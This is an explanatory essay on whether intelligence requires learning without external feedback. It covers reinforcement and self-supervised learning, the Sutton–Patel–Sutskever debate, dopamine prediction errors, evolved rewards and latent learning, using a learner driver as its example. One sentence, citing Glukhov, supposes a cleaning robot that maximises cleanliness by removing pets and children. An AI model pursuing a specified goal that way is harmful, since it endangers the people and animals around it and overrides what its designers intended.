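# Learning without external feedback: whether intelligence requires it, and how human judgement develops

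## What counts as feedback, and the claim that life supplies no labels

Feedback is information about how good an action or answer was, which the learner can use to change. Learning without external feedback is learning in which none of this information comes from outside the learner. Psychologists and neuroscientists study such learning in people and animals, and AI researchers study it in machines. Some hold that general intelligence, roughly the ability to become competent at the wide range of things that people master, requires learning without external feedback. Others reply that human learners get plenty of feedback, though most of it does not come from a teacher.

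A teenager is in her second week of learning to drive, with her father beside her. On a left-hand bend in a British town she turns the wheel too late, and the car runs wide across the centre line before she pulls it back. No other car is coming. Her father is watching the mirror and says nothing. How could she find out that the movement was a mistake?

If a learner driver's father tells her that she turned too late at a bend, he gives external feedback, which is a verdict from outside the learner. If he tells her that she should have begun to turn at the signpost, he supplies a label, which is the correct answer paired with the case it applies to. He is probably a partial corrector, someone who corrects some of a learner's actions, misses others and is sometimes wrong. A machine can be a partial corrector too. In *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day,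 Thompson and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 newly qualified British drivers up to three times each. Six of them had at some stage driven with a telematics box, which insurers use to monitor driving. They kept to the speed limit at first, but drove a little faster once they noticed that the box did not register every lapse.

Even if nobody comments on an action, it has a consequence, meaning whatever happens afterwards. A learner driver who swerves across a line can see that she has crossed it. This gives her information but doesn't establish that she made a mistake, since a driver who wanted to scare her passenger would count the same swerve as a success. A crash would leave less room for interpretation, but *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016) points out that drivers often make mistakes that don't lead to a crash or other critical event. It concludes that novices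 need feedback from trainers and supervisors as well as from experience.

Something in the driver has to judge what she sees. This internal evaluator can be fright, pain, surprise, a loss of confidence or the sense that an idea does not add up. Day and colleagues interviewed a driver who described almost the same bend. The car had swung out to the other side of the road, and the driver thought it lucky that nothing was coming. No harm had followed, so the driver's judgement rested on a collision that could have happened. Another driver recalled pulling out into a gap, judging afterwards that it had been "a bit close", and timing the move better a month later.

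External feedback seems to work only if the learner has an internal evaluator. The Conversation's *Teaching machines to teach themselves* points out that babies are not born knowing that "good job" is praise and have to work it out. Even a learner who understands the feedback may not act on it. In the randomized trial *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, which enrolled 16- and 17-year-olds with traffic violations, feedback on their driving reduced the miles they drove while speeding but not their rate of risky driving events. That rate fell in the group whose parents were also trained to discuss the feedback with them.

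### Labels, predictions and rewards

Machine learning researchers classify learning methods by the signal that corrects the learner. In supervised learning, that signal is a label, which gives the correct response to an example situation. The learner adjusts itself until its responses match the labels and carry over to new situations. A learner trained to drive this way would study thousands of bends, each labelled with the right steering angle. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in the introduction to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that this method falls short for a learner that has to act, because it is often impractical to obtain examples that are both correct and representative of every situation. They add that in unfamiliar situations, where learning would help most, the learner has only its own experience.

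In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the data. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes the general method. A procedure splits a raw sample, such as a few seconds of video, into an input and a target. The learner predicts the target from the input, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the target, and training adjusts the learner's parameters to minimise the average loss. A language model learns this way by predicting the next word and comparing its prediction with the text. So does a driver who expects the car to be in the middle of the lane a second from now and then sees where it is. The difference is her prediction error, and she needs no teacher to measure it. But the method corrects only her expectations, so if she predicts exactly how wide she will run in a turn, she has no prediction error to learn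 from, even though she took the turn badly.

In reinforcement learning the signal is a reward, usually a single number, which the learner is built to increase. Nobody tells the learner which action would have been best. It tries actions and aims to maximise the expected total *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The driver could learn from a reward of −1 for crossing the line that something was wrong, but would have to find out by trial what was better. Because rewards often come late, most such learners also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. Sutton and Barto liken reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a more farsighted judgement of how pleased one should be with the state of things.

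Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, observe that people usually design both the labels in supervised learning and the rewards in reinforcement learning, so the trainers limit what the machine can learn. Dupoux and colleagues add that a learner can also generate rewards internally, for example from curiosity or novelty, and that well-specified rewards are rare in natural settings.

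The word "external" can be defined in more than one way. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as external. Reward is then external even when the agent's own body computes it, because the reward defines the task. By this definition, the jolt of fear the driver feels on the bend is external to the agent, although most people would say it is inside her. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about her lesson and still disagree about whether her feedback was external, because they define the word differently.

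### From the driver to general intelligence

The argument that general intelligence must do without supplied feedback starts from cases like this one. It has five steps:

1. When people act in real life, no label arrives at the time to show them the correct action.
2. Parents and teachers correct only part of what a learner does.
3. People become competent all the same.
4. So people have autonomous judgement: they can assess their own actions and ideas without an outside verdict, and they get better at assessing them.
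5. So a system that needs labels lacks something that general intelligence has.

Evidence from driving supports the second step fairly well. *Steering teens safe*, a report on a trial of a programme for parents, cites studies in which more than a quarter of parents spent under 25 hours in the car with their learner, mostly in daylight, on residential roads and in light traffic. The third step has support too. Crash risk jumps when novices first drive alone, and according to Simons-Morton and Ehsani, they learn most in the first 1,000 miles and six months after that. Much of the improvement therefore happens without a supervisor. Supervisors may even hide a learner's weaknesses, since they choose the roads and step in for safety.

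The inference to the fourth step is less secure. Simons-Morton and Ehsani say it is unclear what novices learn in those months that makes them safer. The drivers in the study by Day and colleagues did report judging their own manoeuvres, and said that having to decide without an instructor was an important part of becoming skilled. They also all drove faster and took corners more quickly as the weeks went by. The study had only 13 drivers, none of whom had crashed, and their own accounts cannot show whether they judged their manoeuvres correctly.

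Learners without labels can also get worse. Max Planck Society's *Learning without feedback* describes the work of the neuroscientist Franziska Bröker, using the example of a child who has been told once which animals on a farm are sheep and which are goats. If she believes that wool identifies a sheep, she will mistake a woolly goat for one when she returns alone, and the uncorrected guess will strengthen her mistaken rule. If her first idea fits the task, the same process improves her judgement. So the fact that people grow competent without labels in ordinary life suggests that something keeps their self-assessment roughly accurate, but it doesn't show whether that is consequences, evolved signals such as pain, occasional correction or something else.

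Step five moves from human beings to intelligence in general, and from labels to the machines that people build. A program that learns by reinforcement needs no labels, so the literal wording does not apply to it. The version that researchers defend is broader. Dupoux and colleagues say that in current AI systems learning is "outsourced" to human experts, who collect the data, choose the training recipe and write the rewards, whereas a child switches between watching, trying, listening and imagining without anyone arranging it. They consider autonomous learning a core capability for systems meant to work reliably in the real world. Graves and Clancy report that some scientists think a broad enough training regime would suffice for general intelligence, while others think true intelligence needs more independent ways of learning. Their example is a toddler whose grandmother supplies labels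 by pointing out ducks and reward by applauding when the toddler solves a puzzle. The toddler spends the vast majority of her time exploring the world through play and observation, with neither labels nor reward from her grandmother.

### Sutton, Patel and Sutskever

Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, has argued most bluntly that life supplies no labels. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that large language models, which learn by predicting human text, could serve as the base for learning from experience. Sutton answered that the models learn from something no creature meets in normal life, where there is "never any training data that says you should do this action". When Patel asked whether school counted as training data, Sutton partly withdrew the "never" but kept his point, saying that schooling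 comes late and is the exception, and that squirrels learn all about the world without it.

Yet Sutton still thinks learning needs feedback. He complained in the same conversation that a language model has no goal, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward. For an animal, he thinks, reward means avoiding pain and gaining pleasure, and there should be a further component for coming to understand its surroundings. Knowledge of what leads to what comes mostly from observing what follows one's actions. He therefore rejects labels while insisting on consequences and reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the idea that reward captures every goal among three implicit assumptions of the field that researchers should abandon.

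Sutton put the claim about labels more sharply in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview with him and his former student. He argued that no animal learns by supervised learning, because nobody can give it examples of how its muscles should twitch. A pupil who hears that the capital of France is Paris still has to discover which mouth movements produce the word. Javed added that the teacher's movements would make a different sound in the pupil's mouth. An interviewer objected that anyone who wants to prove theorems goes to school. Sutton agreed that learning from others is extremely important but denied that it is literally supervised learning.

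He is right about muscles. Whether his point applies to the rest of driving depends on what counts as an action. Sutton and Barto raise this question in an exercise, where a driver's actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the wheel and pedals, the turning forces on the tyres, or choices of where to go. A parent can't label a muscle twitch, but "brake now" labels a pedal movement and "take the next left" labels a choice of route, so the first step of the argument holds without exception only for muscle twitches.

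Patel replied in October 2025 in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He argues that no regime of machine learning describes human learning perfectly, and that people do some things that resemble supervised learning and others that resemble reinforcement learning. He uses cultural learning as evidence. In the interview he had cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone and each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account and called imitation a small thing on top of trial and error. Patel also sees no sharp line between the two kinds of learning. He argues that a language model guessing the next word is doing reinforcement learning over a very short stretch, with a reward for guessing well.

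That last argument is weak, because its "reward" comes from a comparison with what a person wrote, which is what Sutton objects to. The argument from culture is stronger, and it also applies to the driver. She has probably spent years as a passenger watching other people take bends, so some of her skill may come from examples, though not examples of muscle movements. Patel concedes to Sutton that current systems have basic gaps: they don't keep learning while in use, need far more data than people do, and depend on a stock of human text that will run out.

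In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Patel remarked that a teenager learning to drive gets no ready-made verifiable reward, meaning a reward computed by an automatic check, such as a program's test suite. Sutskever, who leads the AI company SSI, took him to be asking how she can correct herself without an external teacher. He answered that teenagers already have a value function. They sense immediately how badly they are driving and how unsure they are, and after ten hours they are "good to go". He considers this sense extremely robust, with a few exceptions around addiction, and suspects that evolution built emotions into it. He mentioned a patient who lost his emotions and could then hardly make a decision.

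Ten hours is about right for learning basic car control. Simons-Morton and Ehsani cite a study in which most novices learned to steer, stop and keep their lane in about six hours. Learning to judge other drivers takes longer, though nobody knows how long. Authorities recommend or require anywhere from 50 hours of supervised practice in the United States to 120 in the Australian state of Victoria.

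However, this answer doesn't explain where the value function comes from. A value function in the textbook sense is an estimate of future reward, and Sutton and Barto state that without rewards there could be no values. If the teenager has one on her first day of driving, either she developed it from rewards in other settings or evolution supplied it. Sutskever thinks evolution gave people a great deal for seeing and moving, but he doubts that it explains how well they learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He suspects there is a more fundamental principle of learning, which he said he could not discuss. He also said that anything one can do with a value function, one can do without it, just more slowly.

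### What the claim can mean

"Without externally supplied feedback" has weaker and stronger meanings. In the weakest sense, the learner improves without labels or verdicts from other people or their programs. Sutton and Sutskever mean this when they say that people learn without a teacher. In a stronger sense, the learner also improves without ever observing the results of its actions, like someone who gives advice and never hears how things turned out. The driver doesn't fit this sense, because she sees the effect of every movement of the wheel. In the strongest sense, the learner has no evaluative signal at all, not even an internal one such as pain, surprise or confidence.

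None of the three men defends the strongest reading, and it is hard to see how a learner in that condition could tell a better change from a worse one. It could still change through Hebbian learning, a simple scheme that strengthens the links between units active at the same time, without judging whether the result is better. The Max Planck Society account notes that performance in Hebbian models depends on how well the learner's way of representing things suits the task. Any improvement would then depend on a good fit that earlier learning, evolution or a designer had already provided.

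"Requires" can also mean several things. It may be part of a definition, so that nothing counts as generally intelligent unless it can learn in this way. Sutton's preferred definition, which he takes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, does not have that result. It defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so a system that achieved its goals with the help of labels would qualify. "Requires" may instead be a claim about human development, that a child without the ability would not grow into a competent adult. Or it may be a claim about engineering, that nobody can build a generally capable machine without it. On all these readings the requirement is for an ability, which a person can have and still use a teacher whenever there is one.

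No experiment can settle a definition. The claims about people and machines are open to evidence, but not equally:

| What the learner lacks | Human development | Building machines |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and verdicts from others | Testable: compare learners who get much, little or no correction | Testable: train systems without human answers and measure what they can do |
| Consequences from the world | Partly testable: experimenters can withhold outcomes for a while, and some professionals rarely see theirs, but no child grows up without any | Testable: let a system train on its own outputs with no outside check |
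| Any evaluative signal, even an inner one | Only indirectly testable: a patient may lack pain or emotion, never every signal at once | Testable only in part: researchers can remove one signal at a time, but most training methods need some measure of better and worse |

A single generally capable machine that had relied on human labels throughout, and could not learn without them, would refute the engineering claim, while failed attempts to build one would only make the claim more likely. The evidence about people is hard to interpret because the signals come together. A child whom nobody corrects still falls over, feels pain and watches other children, so her success shows that she can learn without being corrected, but not which of the other signals she relied on.

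## How a learner can evaluate itself

A driver who takes a bend badly can correct herself even if her father says nothing, as long as something in her produces an error signal. This signal measures how far off she was and, ideally, in which direction. Theorists have proposed several sources for this signal that don't require a teacher. She can compare her predictions with what happens next, or compare how promising things looked a moment ago with how promising they look now. She can also rely on rewards that evolution built into her nervous system, and she may find getting better at predicting rewarding in itself.

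### The next moment checks the guess

Suppose the driver expects a certain turn of the wheel to carry the car two metres sideways by the end of the bend, but it carries the car only 1.4 metres. Her estimate was 0.6 metres too high. If she corrects it by half the error each time, she will expect 1.7 metres on the next attempt, then 1.55, then about 1.48. Neural networks learn by making many small corrections of this kind, a procedure called gradient descent.

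The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, connects this with predictive processing, the theory that brains constantly predict their sensory input and revise themselves when the predictions fail. If the theory is right, each moment of experience serves as the label for the prediction that came before it, so a learner receives labels for as long as she is awake. Networks trained only to predict pieces of text also came to translate, summarise and hold a conversation, which Rothschild calls one of the field's more startling discoveries.

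But a learner can predict what will happen without knowing what to do about it. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that has learned the order of traffic lights. It can predict green, yellow and red accurately, but that doesn't help it when the light breaks and somebody has to stop the traffic. They consider predicting and knowing what to do different in kind. That seems too strong for a learner that includes its own movements in its predictions, since it can work out what would follow from turning the steering wheel earlier or later. However, to prefer one result to the other, it would also need some estimate of how good each one is.

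### Temporal-difference learning

A value function supplies this estimate by giving each situation *s* a number V(*s*) for the reward still to come. Temporal-difference learning improves these numbers by comparing one estimate with the next. If situation *s* leads to situation *s*′ and brings a reward *r* on the way, the error is

δ = *r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. V(*s*) is what the learner expected before the step. After the step she has the reward she actually received plus a fresh estimate from one moment further on. If the two differ, the later one contains a little more evidence, so she moves V(*s*) a fraction α of the way towards it.

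Suppose a driver values a steady car at 10 and a drifting car at 4, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. She turns too late, the car begins to drift, and she receives no reward at that moment. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −6.4. With a learning rate α of 0.1, her value for the steady car falls from 10 to 9.36. She now has a signal that things have become worse, and by how much, without a crash or an instructor.

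The value of 10 would be right if every moment of steady driving brought a reward of 1, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. Only 1 of the 6.4 points then comes from the reward she missed during the drift. The other 5.4 come from her poorer prospects, because she expected to be in a situation worth 10 and is in one worth 4. A learner with a value function can therefore learn from a mistake before it leads to disaster.

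So far the calculation has lowered the value of the situation before the bend, although the fault lay with the late turn. A variant called Q-learning keeps a separate value for each action in each situation. It computes the new value as

Q(*s*,*a*) ← (1 − α)Q(*s*,*a*) + α[*r* + γ max Q(*s*′,*b*)]

where *a* is the action taken and the maximum runs over the actions *b* available afterwards. If turning late and turning at the signpost both started at 10, turning late drops to 9.36 and turning at the signpost stays where it was. The next time, the driver will prefer the signpost, though nobody has told her that it was the correct answer.

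With repetition, the error signal also comes earlier. Once a fast approach to a bend regularly leads to a drift, the learner values that approach less, and the error appears before the bend. Rothschild points out how much this helps in chess, where the only reward comes at the end of the game and does not show which moves were good. In temporal-difference learning, the learner estimates how promising a position is instead of asking what to play, and it can check that estimate after every move.

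However, temporal-difference learning needs some reward to start from, because it spreads reward back over the events that led to it but cannot create any. If the driver never received a reward, a steady moment followed by another would give an error of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the value of steady driving would fall step by step to zero.

### Dopamine as an error signal

Neuroscientists have found brain activity that closely resembles this error. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out the classic evidence in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. When the juice came without warning, the neurons fired in a burst. After a light or sound had preceded the juice many times, the neurons fired at that signal instead of at the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below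 its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

The formula gives the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting, an unexpected drop produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, a fully expected drop produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a missing drop produces 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The warning signal, which nothing predicts, produces 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Rothschild cites this work as evidence that brains construct their own targets for learning, though he adds that the proposal is somewhat controversial.

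Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the temporal-difference account in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Release Conveys Causal Associations* (2022). They proposed that when something important happens, an animal looks back to work out which earlier event reliably came before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. Such a signal often resembles a reward prediction error, so the juice experiments alone can't separate the two. In mouse experiments designed to do so, Jeong and colleagues found that dopamine release fitted their account better. The two accounts differ over which calculation the brain performs, but in both an animal gets a learning signal from its own nervous system without anyone grading its behaviour. The challenge therefore weakens the case for temporal-difference learning in animals more than the case for self-evaluation.

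### Rewards that evolution built in

Neither account explains why juice is rewarding. Natural selection gives an individual almost no usable feedback, because an animal that dies of a mistake cannot learn from it. The animal's senses provide plenty of information, but *Learning and evolution* notes that this shows only very indirectly how well the animal is doing. The work suggests that evolution can turn sensory information into reinforcement that the animal generates for itself. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can only make behaviour more adaptive if the animal has an innate way to evaluate its actions. Their example is pain, since many things that damage an animal also hurt. They add that this evaluation has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates.

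David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early computer model of a learner that evaluates itself in 1991. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each simulated creature inherits two neural networks. The action network determines what the creature does and changes during its life. The evaluation network rates the creature's situation and guides those changes, but stays fixed for life. Only evolution can improve the evaluation network. A creature that inherits a bad one learns the wrong things and tends to leave fewer offspring.

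Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the best reward function as the one that gives a learner the highest expected fitness across the range of environments it might be born into. Fitness here is a score for the learner's whole life history. Under this definition, the best reward function can differ from fitness itself, as it did in their first experiment.

The researchers put a learner into a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from life to life. The learner gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. It gained none for drinking, but it could not eat when it was thirsty. The learner used Q-learning throughout, and the researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Many of these functions did better than every function that rewarded only the absence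 of hunger. The best one also penalized thirst slightly, giving −0.05 when the learner was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. The difference of 0.04 had to be about right. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the learner did not eat often enough.

In this model, evolution supplied a reward function that reflected what was true in every life, that water helps, and each learner used it to develop a value function that reflected where the water was, which it had to find out for itself. The researchers used a computer to search a small set of reward functions they had chosen, so the experiment shows that a built-in reward can guide this kind of learning, but it doesn't show that animals acquired their rewards this way.

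An animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and other variables within limits, and theories of homeostasis treat a return towards the right level as rewarding. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes this as better grounded in biology than a reward specified by an engineer, but notes that the right levels also need an explanation, which again leads back to evolution.

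The psychologist Donald Campbell described a more general form of self-evaluation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, he coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 for the study of knowledge from an evolutionary point of view. In his theory, as Principia Cybernetica Web summarises it, new ideas and behaviours start as blind trials, and the environment eliminates the bad ones. The trials that survive become knowledge, which can then reject bad trials before the environment does. Campbell called such knowledge a "vicarious selector" because it stands in for selection by the world. Pain, for example, can stop an animal from chewing its own leg long before the injury kills it. Vicarious selectors form a hierarchy in which a selector can itself vary and be selected.

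The teenage driver presumably inherited a dislike of pain, sudden jolts and large objects coming at her quickly, but cars are too recent for her to have inherited a reward for staying in her lane. Singh and colleagues describe how a value function extends inherited rewards, so that whatever predicts a reward comes to act as a reward itself. In this way, a white line in the road can come to alarm her even though she inherited no response to white lines.

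### How little a reward can carry

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He considered teaching it by punishment and reward and tried this with a simple machine, but he thought his method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. He also noted that if a teacher has no other way to communicate with a pupil, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot, roughly speaking, exceed the number of rewards and punishments.

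A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Turing imagined a child who has to discover the text of "Casabianca", Felicia Hemans's poem about a boy on a burning ship, by guessing, with a blow for every "no". The poem has ten stanzas, and the first contains 101 letters, so the whole poem has about 1,000. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English text carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for someone who knows the language. With perfectly chosen questions, the child would therefore need roughly 600 to 1,300 answers, and about half would be "no", which makes 300 to 650 blows. A child who knew the alphabet but no English would need about 4.7 bits per letter, or some 4,700 answers.

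A child who hears a poem read aloud gets the whole text in a few minutes. Turing concluded that a pupil needs other, "unemotional" channels of communication, and that rewards can be only part of teaching. He did not add that the limit on how much information rewards and punishments can carry applies to pain as much as to a teacher's blows, because it depends on the number of signals and not on who sends them. A driver who is badly frightened 20 times while learning gets at most 20 bits from whether or not she was frightened at those moments. A reward with eight distinguishable strengths could carry three bits at a time, which is still very little for a skill like driving.

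Most of what the learner learns must therefore reach her in another way. Prediction is the obvious candidate, because what she sees at every moment carries much more information than a verdict. Temporal-difference learning also uses this information, since it learns from which situation followed which and so produces an error at every step, even when the reward is zero. Turing's limit thus helps explain why a learner with few rewards can become competent if she can use everything else she observes, but it doesn't support the idea that she could do without rewards altogether.

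### Curiosity

If prediction supplies most of the information, a learner would benefit from seeking out situations with something to predict. Curiosity can drive this search when it acts as a reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis trace the approach in reinforcement learning to the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced ways to give a machine something like curiosity. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rewards for novelty or surprise, for learning progress (improvement in the learner's model of its environment), and for reaching goals the learner sets itself.

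Surprise alone is a poor guide. Suppose the driver could attend to an empty straight road, a series of bends or the static on a badly tuned radio. If she sought surprise, she would listen to the static for ever, because each crackle is random. A learner rewarded for improving its predictions would choose the bends. If the driver's average error in predicting the car's position there falls from 60 centimetres to 40 in an hour, she earns a reward of 20. She earns nothing for the straight road, where her error stays at zero, or for the static, where it stays high. Psychologists look for a similar preference in infants.

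Singh and colleagues cite a wide body of evidence that animals' curiosity and play do not depend on a past association with food or other biological needs. They think evolution probably made these activities pleasant in themselves because they helped ancestors to reproduce. Their second experiment tested whether selection for fitness could produce such a reward.

The learner lived in the same kind of grid, now with two boxes. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version of the experiment, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so nothing the learner did in that half of its life could raise its fitness. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalised a hungry learner slightly less at the moment a box came open (−0.01) than at other times (−0.05). Learners with this reward practised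 opening boxes while the boxes were empty, and started eating at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Learners whose reward reflected only eating had to learn at that point how to get food from the boxes.

The experiment shows how practice that has no useful result at the time can help later, and why a learner might do it without a teacher. But a learner can't use curiosity to tell good driving from bad. A teenager who spends an evening skidding round an empty car park, and predicts her skids better each time, makes excellent learning progress. She may become a safer driver, or she may only come to enjoy skidding.

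Zhou and colleagues have a different reservation, that curiosity ties a learner to its current environment, so what it learns may not help elsewhere. They propose to reward an agent for the state of its own knowledge instead. Knowledge is valuable, in their view, if the agent can rework it into many different forms and control which form results. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that learns melodies and keeps a library of useful patterns, such as repeating a phrase. A new pattern becomes a candidate for the library only after it has proved useful in a task, and the reward for the task depends on how closely the agent matches a given target melody. So even this proposal, which rewards the agent for the state of its own knowledge, first filters new patterns by an outside standard.

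### Labels that the learner constructs

Rothschild draws on prediction and temporal-difference learning to reply to Sutton, who says that supervised learning does not happen in nature. He argues that a label lets a learner evaluate and improve its present answer, and that anything else that does this can serve as a label, whether or not a person supplied it. He arranges modern AI's achievements by how much work it takes to obtain the labels. For sorting photographs of cats, people write them. For a language model, the text already contains them. For an image generator, a program adds random noise to a picture and the network has to predict that noise, so the noise is the label. For chess, the learner has to compute its targets from its own later estimates, as in temporal-difference learning. He finds supervised learning at the core of each system, including those that do not appear to use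 it.

Rothschild accepts that it would be trivial to describe all learning as supervised by calling anything a label. He finds it significant that so many problems have supervised versions that networks can actually solve. He mentions one exception, which is that deep networks fail to recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them, even with extensive data. He also concedes Sutton's literal point that nature does not give organisms ready-labelled sets of examples, but suggests that organisms may turn their experience into supervised problems. He supports this with the evidence on prediction and dopamine, which he describes as suggestive.

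The reply explains how people could learn without labels or verdicts from other people, so it is compatible with the claim that they do. It does not show that a learner can improve without observing any consequences, because both the next sensation and the next estimate of value depend on what the world does after the learner acts. It counts against the strongest reading of the claim, that a learner improves with no evaluative signal at all, because learning depends on such a signal in all of Rothschild's examples.

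If people also need labels and construct them, as Rothschild argues, then a system's need for labels doesn't show that it lacks something general intelligence has. A machine might instead lack the ability to construct its own. Rothschild attributes the breakthroughs in AI partly to the ingenuity of researchers who found the right way to recast each problem. Nobody recasts the problem of driving for a teenager, so she still differs from the machine even if both learn with labels.

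A label for what happens also differs from a label for what to do. When a language model predicts the next word, the two coincide, because the next word is also the word a person chose to write. This is why Rafiee and Sutton can describe the training as imitation of human data, with standards that come from outside, while Rothschild emphasises that the labels need no human annotator. For the driver the two labels differ, so she needs values as well as predictions, and her values are estimates that may be wrong.

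### What keeps the evaluator accurate

An internal evaluator can be consistent and still mistaken. Suppose the driver does not mind drifting, so a drifting car gives her the same reward as a steady one, 1 per moment, and has the same value, 10. When she runs wide, her error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. Her estimates are consistent, so she learns nothing from the bend. Temporal-difference learning removes inconsistencies between successive estimates. It can correct estimates that are consistent but wrong only if a reward or penalty eventually arrives that differs from what they predict.

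When disasters are rare, a learner may take too long to correct its errors from its own results. If pulling out into small gaps carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash each time, a driver has about an 82 per cent chance of doing it 200 times without crashing. She will have saved a few seconds each time, so a value function based on her own results will rate small gaps as good. Most such drivers would need something else to correct them, such as an inherited fear of near collisions, the ability to imagine a crash, or another person's warning.

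Inherited rewards have a similar weakness on a longer timescale. In Ackley and Littman's model, nothing in a creature's lifetime can correct its evaluation network. Evolution has tested such rewards only in the conditions in which ancestors lived. They can fail with addictive drugs, which are powerfully rewarding but do the body no good. In Campbell's hierarchy, observations correct predictions, rewards correct values, and survival corrects rewards, but survival does this only in populations over generations, too late for the individual.

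If the ultimate standard comes from evolution, one could say that a self-taught learner has had external feedback all along. Turing's proposal gives this some support. He compared the structure of his child machine to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. On this comparison, evolution does for an animal what a programmer does for a machine. Vacslav Glukhov (2022) argues similarly in *Reward is not enough* that standards have to come from outside. He objects that a robot meant to maximise the cleanliness of a kitchen might get rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. It could hardly learn not to kill by trial and error, so he concludes that somebody has to impose the prohibition beforehand.

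By contrast, Singh and colleagues argue that all rewards are internal, because an animal's reward signals always arise inside the animal, for instance in its dopamine system. They conclude that distinguishing internal from external reward is not useful. The enactive tradition in cognitive science, which Rafiee and Sutton draw on, goes further. It holds that because a living thing has to keep itself in existence, some events are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks, and in that sense its standards are its own. Rafiee and Sutton believe that no machine has yet achieved this.

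Rafiee and Sutton also distinguish whether an agent evaluates its own behaviour from whether the criteria come from the agent, two questions that this disagreement conflates. In their view, an ordinary reinforcement learner does evaluate its behaviour through experience, but by criteria that somebody else has set. Much the same seems true of the driver. Evolution gave her some of her criteria before she was born, but she judges her late turn on a particular bend herself. If external feedback means a verdict on an action, then evolution does not supply any.

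This answer should also apply to machines. If designers give a robot a general damage signal and leave it to learn jobs they never thought of, the robot evaluates itself in the same sense as the driver does, even though they chose the signal. A robot does not evaluate itself in this sense if its designers must write a new reward for every new job. The driver needed no new reward for driving because what she inherited was general enough to cover it, even though driving is too recent for evolution to have prepared her for it.

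## Experiments on animals and adults who learn without feedback

Experimenters can test whether a learner can evaluate itself by withholding external feedback and seeing whether it still improves. They have tried this with rats in mazes and with adults who judged faint images or chose between symbols whose value they did not know. The experiments did not all withhold the same kind of feedback, so their results bear on different meanings of "without feedback".

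### A maze without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a complicated maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and a second group never did. For a third group, the food box stayed empty until day 11 and held food from then on. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook account, reports that the rats that always found food made fewer errors each day, while those that never found food kept making many. In the third group, errors dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats then did as well as the ones that had found food every day.

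Tolman concluded that the third group had learned the layout during the unrewarded days but had no reason to use this knowledge until there was food to reach. He called this latent learning. It distinguishes learning from performance, because the rats' behaviour on day 10 gave little sign of what they knew. A teenager who has been a passenger for years may likewise know the road to the station but show it only when she first has to drive there. Ormrod (2008) notes that the early behaviourists had equated learning with a change in behaviour. The result cast doubt on that view and on Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which holds that satisfying results strengthen the behaviour that led to them.

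The speed of the change is hard to explain by reward alone. Suppose the maze has ten choice points in a row and the rat values them all at zero. When it finds food on day 11, the basic temporal-difference rule raises only the value of the last choice point, because each earlier move is between two points valued at zero. The ninth choice point gains value on day 12 and the first on day 20. A rat that already knows where each turn leads can work back from the food through the whole maze at once. Some versions of the rule spread credit over every step of a rewarded run, but they would also credit the wrong turns in that run.

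Behaviourists objected that the unfed rats did get some reward. An experimenter took them out of the maze at the end of each run, which may have been a relief, and exploring may be pleasant in itself. Such rewards are hard to rule out. Singh and colleagues' simulated learners practised on empty boxes because a built-in reward favoured it, but an observer who looked only for food would have called that practice unrewarded. A defender of the law of effect can add that a small reward is enough to teach a rat the route, while only food makes it hurry. But the defender then concedes that the rats learned the maze before food gave them a reason to run it well.

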